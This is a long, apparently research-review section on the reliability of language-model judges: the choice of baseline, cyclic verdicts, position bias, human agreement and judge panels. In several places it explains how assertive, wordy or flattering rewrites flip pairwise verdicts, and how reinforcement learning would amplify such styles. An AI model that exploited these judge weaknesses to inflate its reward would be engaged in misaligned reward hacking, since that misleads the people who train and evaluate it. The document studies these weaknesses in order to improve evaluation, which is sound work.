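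### Twenty-two baselines on the same responses

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested the choice of baseline directly. They took 22 models' answers to the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard's second edition and had five openly available judge models compare every pair, about 866,000 comparisons in all. From these they built a ranking for each judge and each possible baseline, and compared it with two others: the same judge's all-pairs ranking and the human ranking from Chatbot Arena. Their measure of agreement was Kendall's τ:

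τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, agreement with the all-pairs ranking ranged from 0.957 with Gemma 3 27B as the baseline to 0.818 with o3, the strongest model in the pool. The Gemma ranking reverses 5 of the 231 pairs, and the o3 ranking reverses 21.

Agreement with the human ranking ran from 0.581 with Qwen3 32B as the baseline to 0.324 with o3, which means that about 21% and 34% of pairs were in the opposite order. The paper's text gives this gap as 0.19, but the figures in its table differ by 0.26. The results for all five judges, again measured against the human ranking, are:

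| Judge | All pairs | Average over 22 baselines | Best baseline | o3 as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.495 | 0.480 | 0.581 | 0.324 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.514 | 0.510 | 0.590 | 0.305 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.429 | 0.415 | 0.505 | 0.295 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.419 | 0.413 | 0.495 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.333 | 0.343 | 0.419 | 0.257 |

For every judge, o3 was the worst of the 22 baselines, both in this table and against the all-pairs ranking. Judging all pairs takes 11 times as many judgements as using one baseline, yet it agreed with people barely more than an average baseline did. The all-pairs ranking is therefore useful for checking one judge's consistency, but it shouldn't be treated as the true ranking.

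Agreement with the all-pairs ranking is highest for mid-ranked baselines and falls towards the strongest and weakest. The evidence for this drop is better for strong baselines than for weak ones. Llama 4 Maverick, a weak model in this pool, was among the worst baselines when DeepSeek-v3 was the judge (0.827 agreement), but it was better than average with both GPT-OSS judges, which may also have ranked the models differently.

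A smaller test on AlpacaEval supports the finding about weak baselines. Among 11 models, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B were the best baselines, and each reversed the order of only one of the 55 model pairs. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo reversed six, and Falcon 40B, an early open model, reversed 11.

### Why extreme baselines waste comparisons

DeepSeek-v3 preferred o3's answer to every other model's on about 500 of the 750 prompts. A comparison between two models is informative only if they get different verdicts against the baseline, which happens less often when the baseline beats every model. Across all prompts and pairs of models, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that 45% of comparisons were informative with o3 as the baseline, 51% with Llama 4 Maverick and 61% with o3 Mini, the highest of any baseline. Baselines with a higher share of informative comparisons tended to produce rankings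 that agreed better with the all-pairs ranking, and this share accounted for about 59% of the variation in agreement.

These percentages depend on the form of the verdict. The judges used a five-point scale, from a clear loss through a tie to a clear win, so a slight loss and a clear loss to o3 count as different. If the judges had recorded only whether a model beat the baseline, the 500 prompts that o3 swept would not have distinguished between any of the other 21 models. On each of the other 250 prompts, at most 110 of the 210 pairs among those models could have received different verdicts. The informative share for o3 would then have been at most about 17%. For a trainer who uses win-or-lose verdicts, an extreme reference is therefore less informative than the 45% suggests.

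The informative share also counts verdicts that differ by mistake. A judge that chose among the five verdicts at random would give two models different verdicts 80% of the time, a higher share than the best baseline in the study achieved. So a high share is only useful if the judge is reasonably accurate, and it is a poor way to compare judges.

Whether a baseline is middling depends on which models are being ranked. o3 Mini worked well for the 22 models, but most of the small models that Lushtaku and colleagues tested were far weaker than the baselines in Arena-Hard's second edition. Five of them, from SmolLM3-3B down to EuroLLM-1.7B, had win rates between 0% and 4%, a range so narrow that it is very hard to tell the models apart. On AlpacaEval, the same five ranged from 1% to 28%. The baseline doesn't explain all of this difference, because the two benchmarks also use different prompts.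 Lushtaku and colleagues also rated the models from comparisons with many different opponents, using the Elo scale, a rescaled Bradley–Terry score on which a 400-point difference corresponds to odds of ten to one. The five models' ratings ranged from 357 to 643.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also worked out how many prompts are enough to rank two models through a baseline. Ignore the prompts on which both models got the same verdict, and suppose that the better model did better on 55% of the rest. For a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of informative prompts required is

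n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 617

Dividing the 617 informative prompts needed by the informative share gives a total of about 1,012 prompts with the best baseline (617 / 0.61) and about 1,372 with o3. Arena-Hard has 750. If the better model did better on 60% of the informative prompts, 251 prompts would be enough with the best baseline and 341 with o3, so the benchmark can detect moderate differences but not small ones. A test that also uses the size of each difference needs fewer prompts. In a simulation with an informative share of 54%, it needed 930 prompts to detect the small difference, compared with 1,143 for the simpler test.

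For this reason, Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against using a baseline when it is unnecessary. To determine whether model A is better than model B, the judge can compare them directly. If A wins 55% of the direct comparisons, 617 judgements are enough, while going through the best baseline takes 1,012 prompts with two judgements each. With three models, comparing all the pairs requires no more comparisons than comparing each model with an outside baseline. For larger pools, they recommend a pilot. Pilots with ten prompts and eight or more models gave estimates of the informative share that correlated above 0.9 with the full results, and reliably identified the least informative baselines.

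Adding prompts didn't make up for a bad baseline. As the number of prompts grew towards 600, the average baseline's agreement with the human ranking caught up with that of the all-pairs method, but o3's stayed far below. In another test, the researchers added randomly chosen baselines one at a time. Average agreement with the all-pairs ranking rose from 0.92 with one baseline to 1 with all 22 models, which is the all-pairs method itself. This gain of 0.08 was smaller than the 0.10 gap between a random baseline and the strongest model. The researchers didn't report whether several baselines agreed better with people, but the small difference between the all-pairs and average columns above suggests that the improvement would be slight.

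### Does the baseline matter as much as the judge?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the choice of baseline matters. Replacing the worst judge with the best raised the all-pairs method's agreement with people by 0.181. For a given judge, replacing the worst baseline with the best raised agreement by 0.16 to 0.30, according to their full tables.

The comparison makes the baseline's effect look larger relative to the judge's, because the gap between best and worst tends to widen with the number of options, and there were 22 baselines but only five judges. Much of the gap also comes from one model, o3. Without it, the gaps between baselines shrink to between 0.13 and 0.20. The standard deviation, a fairer measure, is between 0.04 and 0.07 across the baselines for any one judge, and about 0.07 across the judges. The baseline thus matters nearly as much as the judge and deserves more attention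 than it usually gets, but most of the benefit comes from avoiding an extreme one.

### Verdicts that form cycles

A baseline can also mislead when the judge's preferences are non-transitive. If A beats the baseline and B loses to it, A ranks above B, but the judge might still prefer B when comparing the two directly. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often non-transitive preferences occur. They used 20 models' answers to the AlpacaEval prompts, with GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. Each judge read every pair in both orders, twice per order, and the researchers averaged its probabilities.

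Their simpler measure is the percentage of prompts on which the verdicts among three models are inconsistent. They treated any probability between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie, so inconsistent verdicts include A tying with B, B tying with C, and A beating C. In the table, the models in each set of three are A, B and C from strongest to weakest, and "without ties" counts every probability above 0.5 as a win.

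| Gap from A to B | Gap from B to C | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| large | large | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| large | small | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| small | large | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| small | small | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

With GPT-4-Turbo, inconsistency was most common when all three models were close in strength. Each row covers only one set of three models, but the pattern also held when Xu and colleagues checked every possible set. There was no such pattern with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

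Most of the inconsistent cases involve ties. When ties are excluded, even the highest figure is below 3%, whereas tossing a coin for each of the three verdicts would produce a cycle 25% of the time. The low figures for GPT-3.5-Turbo don't show that it is a good judge, because a judge that always preferred the longer answer would never produce a cycle.

The second measure tests the Bradley–Terry model more strictly, by predicting one win rate from the other two:

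log-odds(A beats C) = log-odds(A beats B) + log-odds(B beats C)

Xu and colleagues then measure how far the observed probabilities are from the predicted ones. For example, GPT-4-Turbo as a contestant won 50% of the time against GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. The formula predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. By this measure, GPT-3.5-Turbo deviated about twice as much as GPT-4-Turbo.

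Changing the judge's instructions either barely reduced its inconsistency or increased it. On the three closely matched models, GPT-4-Turbo gave inconsistent verdicts on 68 prompts, and a checklist of criteria reduced this only to 64. Asking it to reason in writing first raised the number to 153, although its verdicts then depended less on the order of the responses. This increase matters for trainers who choose reasoning judges for their greater accuracy in ranking pairs. *ELSPR* (2025) instead removes non-transitive preferences from a judge's training data.

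### From cycles to rankings

The win rates among the 20 models, averaged over all the prompts, contained no cycles. A cycle appeared only when the researchers kept one randomly chosen judgement per pair and prompt instead of averaging four. Changing the baseline nevertheless changed the ranking. Only 20% of the models had the same rank with all 20 baselines, and an average of 61% kept their rank when one baseline was swapped for another.

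Xu and colleagues attribute these changes to non-transitivity, but a consistent judge could also produce them. Suppose model A's answers to three prompts have hidden scores of 3, 3 and 3, model B's have 5, 5 and 0, and the judge always prefers the higher-scoring answer. Against a baseline that scores 2 on every prompt, A wins three comparisons and B wins two. Against a baseline that scores 4 on every prompt, A wins none and B still wins two. The ranking reverses because B is better than A on some prompts and worse on others. Keeping the same rank is also a strict test, because when two adjacent models swap places, both count as having moved.

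The proposed remedy is a round-robin tournament, which compares every model with every other and converts the results into ratings with a Bradley–Terry model. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 81.4%, using AlpacaEval's single baseline, to 85.4%. When both methods also corrected for the judge's preference for long answers, the correlation was 95.0% with the single baseline and 96.4% with the tournament. By Kendall's τ, the length-corrected tournament ranked 13 of the 190 model pairs in the opposite order to Chatbot Arena, compared with 17 for length-corrected AlpacaEval. The length correction alone reduced AlpacaEval's reversals from 35 to 17, so it improved agreement with Chatbot Arena far more than removing the baseline did.

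Some of the tournament's gain may be unrelated to cycles. AlpacaEval's baseline, GPT-4-Turbo, has the third-highest win rate of the 20 models and was also the judge. A mid-ranked baseline might have achieved part of the same improvement with a tenth of the judgements, but Xu and colleagues don't report how well the results from each baseline agreed with people's preferences. They also tested a tournament that needs fewer comparisons. It places each new model by comparing it with about log₂(M) opponents, mostly ones close to its estimated strength, and it performed almost as well as the full round robin.

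### Informative baselines and inconsistent verdicts

The two studies seem to conflict on how strong the baseline should be. A baseline is most informative when it is similar in strength to the models being ranked, but a good judge is also most likely to contradict itself when comparing similar models.

The benefit of a middling baseline appears to outweigh the harm from cycles. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' measurements of agreement already include the effect of any cycles, and middling baselines still did best. To see why with a rough calculation, suppose there are three equally good models, one of them the baseline, and a judge whose verdicts form a cycle on 2.86% of prompts and are otherwise consistent. The baseline will separate the other two models on about 35% of prompts, and a direct comparison would contradict the result on only 8% of those. An extreme baseline would produce fewer contradictions,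 but it would also separate the two models on far fewer prompts.

The 8% is probably optimistic for training, because it is based on four judgements per pair from GPT-4-Turbo, while many trainers use one judgement from a smaller model. A verdict can also be wrong without being part of a cycle.

### What carries over to training

The case against extreme references should also apply to fine-tuning, because saturation depends on the gap between a candidate and its reference, whatever the purpose of the comparison. The candidates in training are several responses from one model, which are usually closer in quality than answers from 22 different models, so the useful range of references is probably narrower. Don-Yehiya and colleagues note that a leaderboard's baseline has to get stronger as the models do. This adds to the case for taking references from the current model, or for using a ladder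 of texts like that of Lei and colleagues.

The pilot also applies to fine-tuning. Before training, a developer could sample a few candidates for some prompts, compare them with each possible reference, and drop any reference that rarely distinguishes between them. Repeating the check during training would show when a fixed reference had become too weak.

Other results transfer less well, because a leaderboard ranks models by their average over hundreds of prompts. With 750 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 0.018, compared with 0.18 for one candidate's win rate against eight references. Gao, Liu and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of judgements, leaderboards do better with more prompts than with more comparisons per prompt. A trainer can also average out random errors by using more prompts, since they all update the same model. But extra prompts don't help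 to decide which of eight responses to the periodic-table question deserves the highest reward.

Averaging also hides how the baseline performs on each prompt. A model that is middling overall might write excellent answers to half the prompts and terrible ones to the rest, and so be a poor reference for almost every prompt. A leaderboard normally has to use one baseline for a whole category of prompts, but a trainer can choose a different reference for each prompt. The reversal in the example with scores of 3, 3 and 3 can't occur within a single prompt if the judge follows hidden scores, so some of the instability in leaderboard rankings won't appear in training.

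The models on a leaderboard also don't change, whereas a model in training changes in response to the verdicts. If the judge overrates a style when comparing it with a particular reference, a leaderboard will misplace a few models, but reinforcement learning will make the style more common with every update. Kendall's τ can't measure this effect, and none of these studies trained a model. A direct test would train copies of one model against weak, middling and strong references, with the same judge and the same number of comparisons, and then have people compare the results.

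## Tests of judges: how reliable comparative verdicts are

The leaderboard studies changed the baseline and left the judge alone. Training also depends on whether the judge's verdicts are worth rewarding in the first place. People who call a judge reliable can mean any of four things:

- It gives the same verdict when it reads the same pair again.
- It picks the same interaction when the two change places.
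- It agrees with other judges.
- Its verdicts track the quality it was asked about.

Comparative verdicts can be reliable without being valid. A program that always picked the longer of two lessons would give the same verdict every time, regardless of the order in which they were presented, and every copy of the program would give that verdict too. But the verdict wouldn't show whether either lesson was accurate.

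### Confident, wordy and flattering answers

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence against comparisons. It tests whether a judge told to assess one thing gets distracted by another, and whether this happens more often when the judge compares two responses than when it rates one.

Their first experiment used 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting rules that a program can check, such as a fixed number of paragraphs or a required keyword. GPT-4 wrote a response that followed all three rules, then rewrote it to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering while still following them. The judges were a small and a large model from each of the Llama and Qwen families. They either rated a single response from 1 to 7 or compared two responses in both orders, with ties allowed. Their instructions mentioned only the formatting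 rules.

Since both versions followed every rule, a tie was the right answer. The table shows how often each judge gave one.

| Judge | Tie in the comparison | Equal pointwise scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.3% | 88.0% |

The judges tended to choose the rewritten version. The smaller models often favoured the wordy version, and assertiveness worked best on the larger models.

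The pointwise figures look better than they should, because a judge that gave every response a 7 would do well on them without telling good responses from bad. To address this in a harder version of the test, Tripathi and colleagues had GPT-4 write responses that broke one, two or all three rules, and then made those responses more assertive. The two large judges usually identified the better response in either format before the tone was changed. The assertive tone made their comparisons much less accurate, especially when the worse response broke only one or two rules, but their pointwise scores stayed about as accurate as before.

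The second experiment used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six models from 2023. The judges first gave a verdict on each pair of answers. Another model, o3-mini, then rewrote the losing response under instructions not to change its factual claims, including incorrect ones. The rewritten response overtook the other response in about 35% of comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when the judge scored the two separately (pointwise). The gap appeared with every judge and every feature, with flip rates of 25.5% to 42.5% for comparisons and 7% to 12% for pointwise scores.

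If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, a 35% flip rate would mean that changing the tone of a losing response could raise its expected reward from 0 to 0.35. Reinforcement learning would quickly produce this change in tone.

The MT-Bench figure probably overstates the problem. o3-mini writes better than most of the models whose answers it edited, so some rewrites may have been clearer as well as more confident. The experiment did not include neutral rewrites, which would have shown how many verdicts flip after any edit. A comparison can also detect a modest improvement that a score from 1 to 7 misses. The formatting experiment is less open to these objections because a program had checked which response was better.

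Stable scores can also be wrong. In a third experiment, Tripathi and colleagues ranked the six models by each method and made the three lowest-ranked ones more assertive. Those models climbed sharply in the comparative ranking and moved less in the pointwise ranking. But according to the paper, pointwise scoring had placed GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, among the low-ranked models. A trainer using those scores would have had a signal that was hard to manipulate but a poor measure of answer quality.

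### Why a feature can matter side by side and not alone

People show a similar pattern. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered about $24 if it was the one that looked new and about $20 if it was the larger one. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, about $27 against $19.

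Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. When people see two dictionaries side by side, the number of entries becomes easy to evaluate and starts to affect their judgement.

The same explanation would fit the results on assertive answers, although none of these experiments tested it. A judge can check whether a response has three paragraphs by reading it on its own, but will find it hard to say whether the tone is confident enough without a more confident version to compare it with.

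Hsee's example also shows that comparison can improve a judgement. Dictionary buyers ought to care about the number of entries, but only the people who saw both dictionaries gave it much weight. Comparison brings out whatever is hard to assess alone, which may be a trivial difference in tone or a real difference in depth. Tripathi and colleagues deliberately chose irrelevant features, so their experiments could show the harm of comparison but not the benefit.

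A third text can also change a verdict. In a separate test, two Llama 3 models ranked three responses, then ranked them again after one had been replaced. The order of the other two reversed in 10.5% of cases with the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.1% with the 70-billion-parameter one. When the replaced text came first in the prompt, the figures rose to 17.0% and 13.5%. Some reversals may be ordinary variation in the judge. Still, when a judge sees several candidates at once, as in some tournament methods, each verdict is likely to depend a little on the rest of the group.

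Ratings and rankings of the same responses often conflict as well. Bansal, Dang and Grover, in *Peering Through Preferences* (2024), collected both kinds of feedback from people and from a language model. The preferences implied by the ratings disagreed with the rankings about 60% of the time, both for people and for the model. Ties may explain part of this, since two responses can get the same rating. Models aligned with rankings did better than models aligned with ratings when evaluators compared each response with a reference response, but not when they rated responses one at a time.

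### Rating and comparing the same items

The case for comparisons starts from the claim that language models are better at ranking responses than scoring them. Wang and colleagues, whose win-counting method appeared earlier, base this claim on their finding that a judge that compares responses ranks pairs better than a conventional reward model trained on the same preferences. They call the result preliminary. It doesn't isolate the effect of comparing, because the comparative judge also reasoned in writing and learned from the annotators' written reasons, and either could have helped.

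*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) offers a cleaner test, because the same model judged the same pairs of responses in three formats. It scored each response alone, scored both in one prompt, or picked the better one. The pairs comprised 2,985 from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and 1,132 from MT-Bench. A judge got one point for picking the response that people preferred and half a point for a tie, so guessing would score 50%.

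The table shows each format's percentage from the better of two versions, one with a brief written explanation before the verdict and one without.

| Judge | Benchmark | Scored alone | Scored together | Which is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | RewardBench | 88.0 | 87.6 | 90.5 |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 83.6 | 86.8 | 87.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench | 79.3 | 76.8 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench | 81.5 | 82.3 | 80.0 |
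| Mistral-7B | RewardBench | 72.1 | 71.0 | 63.9 |
| Mistral-7B | MT-Bench | 74.0 | 80.4 | 73.5 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | RewardBench | 75.2 | 70.8 | 69.7 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | MT-Bench | 81.6 | 80.9 | 75.4 |

Comparing two responses isn't always more accurate than scoring each one alone. GPT-4o did best when it said which response was better, but the three small judges did worst that way, and on RewardBench they did best when they scored each response alone. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that a judge must be capable enough to make use of the second response. Jia and colleagues' comparative judge also matched people less often than their pointwise model did.

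One part of RewardBench consists of 456 difficult chat pairs, which Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, describe as containing subtle differences in reasoning and trade-offs between correctness and style. On these pairs, even the better versions of the small judges got only 41% to 45% right when they scored both responses together, compared with 54% to 59% when they scored each response alone. Guessing would get 50% right, so a score of 41% means that something about the worse responses led the judge to prefer them. This fits the finding that judges give more weight to appealing surface features when they see responses side by side.

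Pointwise scoring misses some real differences between responses. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's most probable score on a nine-point scale was the same for both responses in 17% of pairs, and Llama's in 35%. Wang, Zhang and Choi then averaged the scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. The average was higher for the right response in 72% of GPT-4o's tied pairs and 69% of Llama's. A trainer who uses pointwise scores can recover many of these differences at no extra cost by keeping the average instead of the most probable score.

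### What averaging over both orders recovers

Judges often favour a response because of its position in the pair, as Claude did in Jia and colleagues' experiment. The usual remedy is to judge each pair twice, once in each order. If the two verdicts contradict each other, many evaluators call the pair a tie. Wang, Zhang and Choi show that calling a tie discards information.

A simple model explains why. Suppose the judge favours A over B by d on content and adds a bonus of b to whichever comes first:

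log-odds(A wins when shown first) = d + b

log-odds(A wins when shown second) = d − b

With d = 0.4 and b = 1, the judge gives A an 80% chance when it comes first and 35% when it comes second. The two verdicts contradict each other, because the judge picks the first interaction both times. But the judge prefers A more strongly when A comes first (80%) than it prefers B when B comes first (65%), so A's average chance across the two orders is 58%. In this model, the average is always above 50% for the interaction with the better content, however large the position bonus is.

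With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, averaging the probabilities before choosing a winner raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench. If each contradictory pair had originally counted as a tie worth half a point, the RewardBench gain would require contradictions on at least about a third of pairs. GPT-4o gained a percentage point or less from the same change because its verdicts seldom depended on the order of the responses.

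Averaging works only if the probabilities are spread across more than one verdict. When GPT-4o wrote an explanation before choosing on RewardBench, the average standard deviation of its verdict fell from 0.065 to 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1. Almost all the probability was then on a single verdict, so averaging could add little. Wang, Zhang and Choi also found that written explanations made severe position bias more common.

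Jayarao and colleagues found the opposite. They tested Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without first producing a long chain of reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter model gave the same verdict in both orders for 91.3% of pairs with reasoning, compared with 83.4% without it. On pairs that test reasoning, the figure rose from 76.4% to 96.4%.

The two studies tested different kinds of reasoning. The Qwen3 models have a built-in reasoning mode, while Wang, Zhang and Choi asked ordinary chat models for a brief explanation and tried only one prompt for each format. A short explanation may do little more than commit the judge to its initial preference. Neither study shows that reasoning in general helps or hurts a judge.

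Reasoning also made the Qwen3 judge harder to distract. After another model made the worse response wordier, the judge's verdict changed in 16.5% of cases with reasoning and 26.1% without. A false statement that 90% of people preferred one response changed about 8% of verdicts with reasoning and 13% without. The judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested gave their verdicts without such reasoning, as far as the paper describes, so a judge that reasons at length might do better on their tests too, though it would not be immune to distraction.

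In training, judging both orders doubles the number of judgements, and many trainers judge each pair only once. They can then either randomise the candidate's position or fix it. Suppose two candidates are as good as their reference and the judge picks the first text 60% of the time. If a coin toss puts one candidate first and the other second, their chances of winning are 60% and 40%, and GRPO may reward the difference. If both are always second, as in Lei and colleagues' method, each wins 40% of the time and neither has an advantage. The fixed position then has the same effect as a slightly stronger reference, and a comparison keeps 96% of the power to separate similar candidates that it would have at a 50% win rate. Random positions are fairer for estimating a model's overall win rate, but a fixed position seems better for ranking candidates against a single reference.

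### How often people agree

Tests of machine judges usually treat human preferences as the right answers, but people often disagree. The agreement rates given earlier were about 63% in Bai and colleagues' 2022 study and, for responses to the same request, about 70% in the more recent study by Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues.

These rates are easier to interpret under a simple assumption. If each of two raters is right with probability a, and they make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability

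a² + (1 − a)²

An agreement rate of 63% then corresponds to raters who are each right about 75% of the time, and a rate of 70% to about 82%. A perfect judge would match one of these raters only 75% or 82% of the time, so a trainer shouldn't expect a machine judge to reach 95% agreement with labels from single raters.

Agreement among raters doesn't always reflect accuracy. If a preference is a matter of taste, there may be no right answer to agree on. If all the raters are drawn to confident answers, they will agree more often without being more accurate, so high agreement doesn't show that they judged the quality in question.

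Benchmarks often leave out comparisons on which people disagreed. The MT-Bench figures in the table above cover only 1,132 of the 1,814 comparisons in the dataset, the ones where everyone who judged the pair picked the same winner. The remaining pairs include many that people found close. A trainer's candidates are likely to be close too, because they come from one model, so judges are probably less accurate in training than on these benchmarks.

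A judge's uncertainty only weakly predicts human disagreement. On 961 MT-Bench comparisons with several human verdicts, Wang, Zhang and Choi found a correlation of 0.19 to 0.27 between the spread of GPT-4o's verdict distribution and the spread of the human verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B showed no significant correlation when it judged which response was better. A trainer therefore can't rely on a judge's probabilities to identify comparisons where human preferences are split.

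### Judging long conversations

A judge comparing two whole conversations has more to read, and the differences between them may be spread over many turns. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed.

Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges*, compared the verdicts of GPT-4o, Grok-3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with human verdicts on four sets of paired text conversations. On pairs that people had not called ties, the models chose the conversation people preferred about 88% to 92% of the time in two sets and 78% to 81% in the other two. These figures are close to those for single responses.

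Including ties lowered accuracy to between 65% and 81%. The results for separate qualities suggest why. Tang and colleagues asked the judges to compare everyday conversations on each of ten qualities. GPT-4o matched the human majority 92% of the time on safety and 86% on accuracy, but only 59% on how interactive the chatbot was and 54% on its emotional quality. Llama-3-8B scored just 18% on safety, probably because most pairs of everyday conversations are equally safe, so the right answer is a tie, and the small judge did not give one. If so, this is the same bias against ties that Tripathi and colleagues found with single responses.

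*InterMT* reports much worse results for conversations that mix text and images. Its annotators scored both individual turns and whole conversations on nine qualities, including coherence and the match between text and image. The models' scores agreed with the annotators' about 60% of the time for single turns and markedly less often for whole conversations.

That conclusion holds for the paper's ratings but not for its comparisons. Across the models and prompts tested, the average correlation between machine and human ratings was about 0.21 for turns and 0.15 for conversations. When the models compared pairs instead, their choices matched people's 52.7% of the time for turns and 52.5% for conversations. Both rates are barely better than guessing, so the comparisons can't show whether turns are easier to judge.

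Images may be part of the difficulty, but the test was also hard because the models had to judge one narrow quality at a time and couldn't declare a tie, even when the two sides were presumably almost equal on that quality. They also tended to favour the same position each time. This result doesn't show that judges can't compare long conversations, since they did much better on text.

*InterMT* also asked the models whether a conversation had achieved what the user wanted, and the best scored 4.38 out of 5 against a human reference answer. The models that did well went through the turns one by one before reaching a conclusion, while the weaker ones gave vague general verdicts. This observation covers only a handful of models, but it suggests a simple improvement, which is to have the judge assess each turn before giving one verdict on the whole conversation. That verdict would still take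 into account the delayed effects that motivate whole-conversation training.

Training data can also teach a judge to notice differences across turns. *MUSIC* creates pairs of conversations for this purpose, with Gemini 1.5 Pro playing both the user and the assistant. In the worse conversation of each pair, Gemini changes the user's request slightly at every turn and answers the changed request, so the replies read well but don't answer what the user asked. The researchers added about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a reward model on the mixture.

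They tested the reward model by having a chatbot write two, four or eight replies at each of three turns and using the model to choose which one to keep. Conversations chosen this way beat those chosen by a reward model trained only on the ordinary pairs, and the lead generally grew with the number of replies. Accuracy on RewardBench also rose, from 85.7% to 87.2%.

However, Gemini 1.5 Pro decided which conversations were better, and it had also written the training pairs and played the user in the test. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn to agree with Gemini about which conversations are better. No person read the conversations, so it remains unclear whether users would have preferred them, as *MUSIC* acknowledges.

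### Learning from several judges

A panel of judges might correct for one judge's peculiar tastes. Tang and colleagues had five language models compare about 11,000 pairs of Chinese conversations and trained a small evaluator on all the verdicts. Although it learned from comparisons, the evaluator scores each conversation separately, which makes it fast. It did better than versions trained on any single judge's verdicts, and on conversations without ties it roughly matched the large models. Changing the number of judges had a modest effect. Dropping DeepSeek-R1, the most reliable of the five, lowered accuracy on paired conversations by 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points, and adding o4-mini changed it by between −0.4 and +2.2 points.

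The method also estimates how reliable each judge is and gives the more reliable ones more influence. It does this without human labels by assuming that judges make mistakes independently, given the true preference. Under this assumption, it treats frequent agreement with the other judges as a sign of reliability.

If five judges made independent mistakes and were each right 80% of the time, a majority would be right 94% of the time. On pairs from Chatbot Arena, the four large models the researchers tested were each right about 80% of the time, and the evaluator trained on five judges reached 81%. Part of the shortfall must come from the human labels, since each user's vote is noisy, and a small evaluator may not capture everything in its training data. Mistakes shared by the judges would also lower the evaluator's accuracy. If all five judges like long answers, the method would treat their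 agreement as evidence that long answers are better. Tang and colleagues warn that biases in the judges may carry over to the evaluator.

The results on assertive, wordy and flattering answers suggest that shared mistakes are common. The four judges came from two developers and differed greatly in size, yet each changed its verdict in 32% to 38% of comparisons on average. A panel of these four would mostly have made the same mistakes.

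### Which errors average out

Whether more judging helps depends on what stays the same each time the judge reads. The table shows what each remedy can do about four kinds of error.

| Source of error | More votes on the same pair | Both orders | More references | More judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance variation between readings | reduces it | reduces it | reduces it | reduces it |
| Favouring one position | no effect | largely removes it | no effect if the candidate's position is fixed | helps if the judges favour different positions |
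| An odd reaction to one reference | no effect | no effect | reduces it | helps if the other judges don't share it |
| A liking for some feature of the candidate, such as length | no effect | no effect | little effect | helps if the other judges don't share it |

More references have little effect on the last kind. If the judge favours length, a long candidate gains an advantage over almost all of its references, and comparing it with a thousand of them would only give a more precise estimate of an inflated win rate. Using a long reference may reduce every candidate's lead, but longer candidates would still do better than shorter ones.

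Results from Jayarao and colleagues can be used to estimate how much of a judge's error is random. They combined several verdicts from the Qwen3 judges run without reasoning, which tripled the computation and raised accuracy by about one percentage point on average across three model sizes and four categories of pairs. On the pairs that test reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy rose from 77.1% to 77.8%. If its errors had been independent from one verdict to the next, a majority of three would have been right about 87% of the time. Nearly all of its mistakes must therefore have recurred each time it read the same pair, as they did with Jia and colleagues' judge of Chinese writing.

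Letting the same model reason before giving one verdict raised its accuracy on those pairs to 96.1%, at about two and a half times the cost of a verdict without reasoning. Showing it a good answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a guide raised accuracy to 85.7%, at about one and a half times the cost. On safety, accuracy was 95.3% with written criteria and 87.7% with reasoning. A trainer with a fixed budget should therefore improve each verdict before paying for more verdicts on the same pair. The gains from voting in Wang and colleagues' training runs don't contradict this, because their judge already reasoned in writing and its repeated verdicts varied more.

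Voting can even make verdicts less accurate. If a judge gets a difficult pair right only 40% of the time, a majority of five independent votes will be right only 32% of the time. The small judges that tended to prefer the worse response on RewardBench's difficult chat pairs were in roughly this position.

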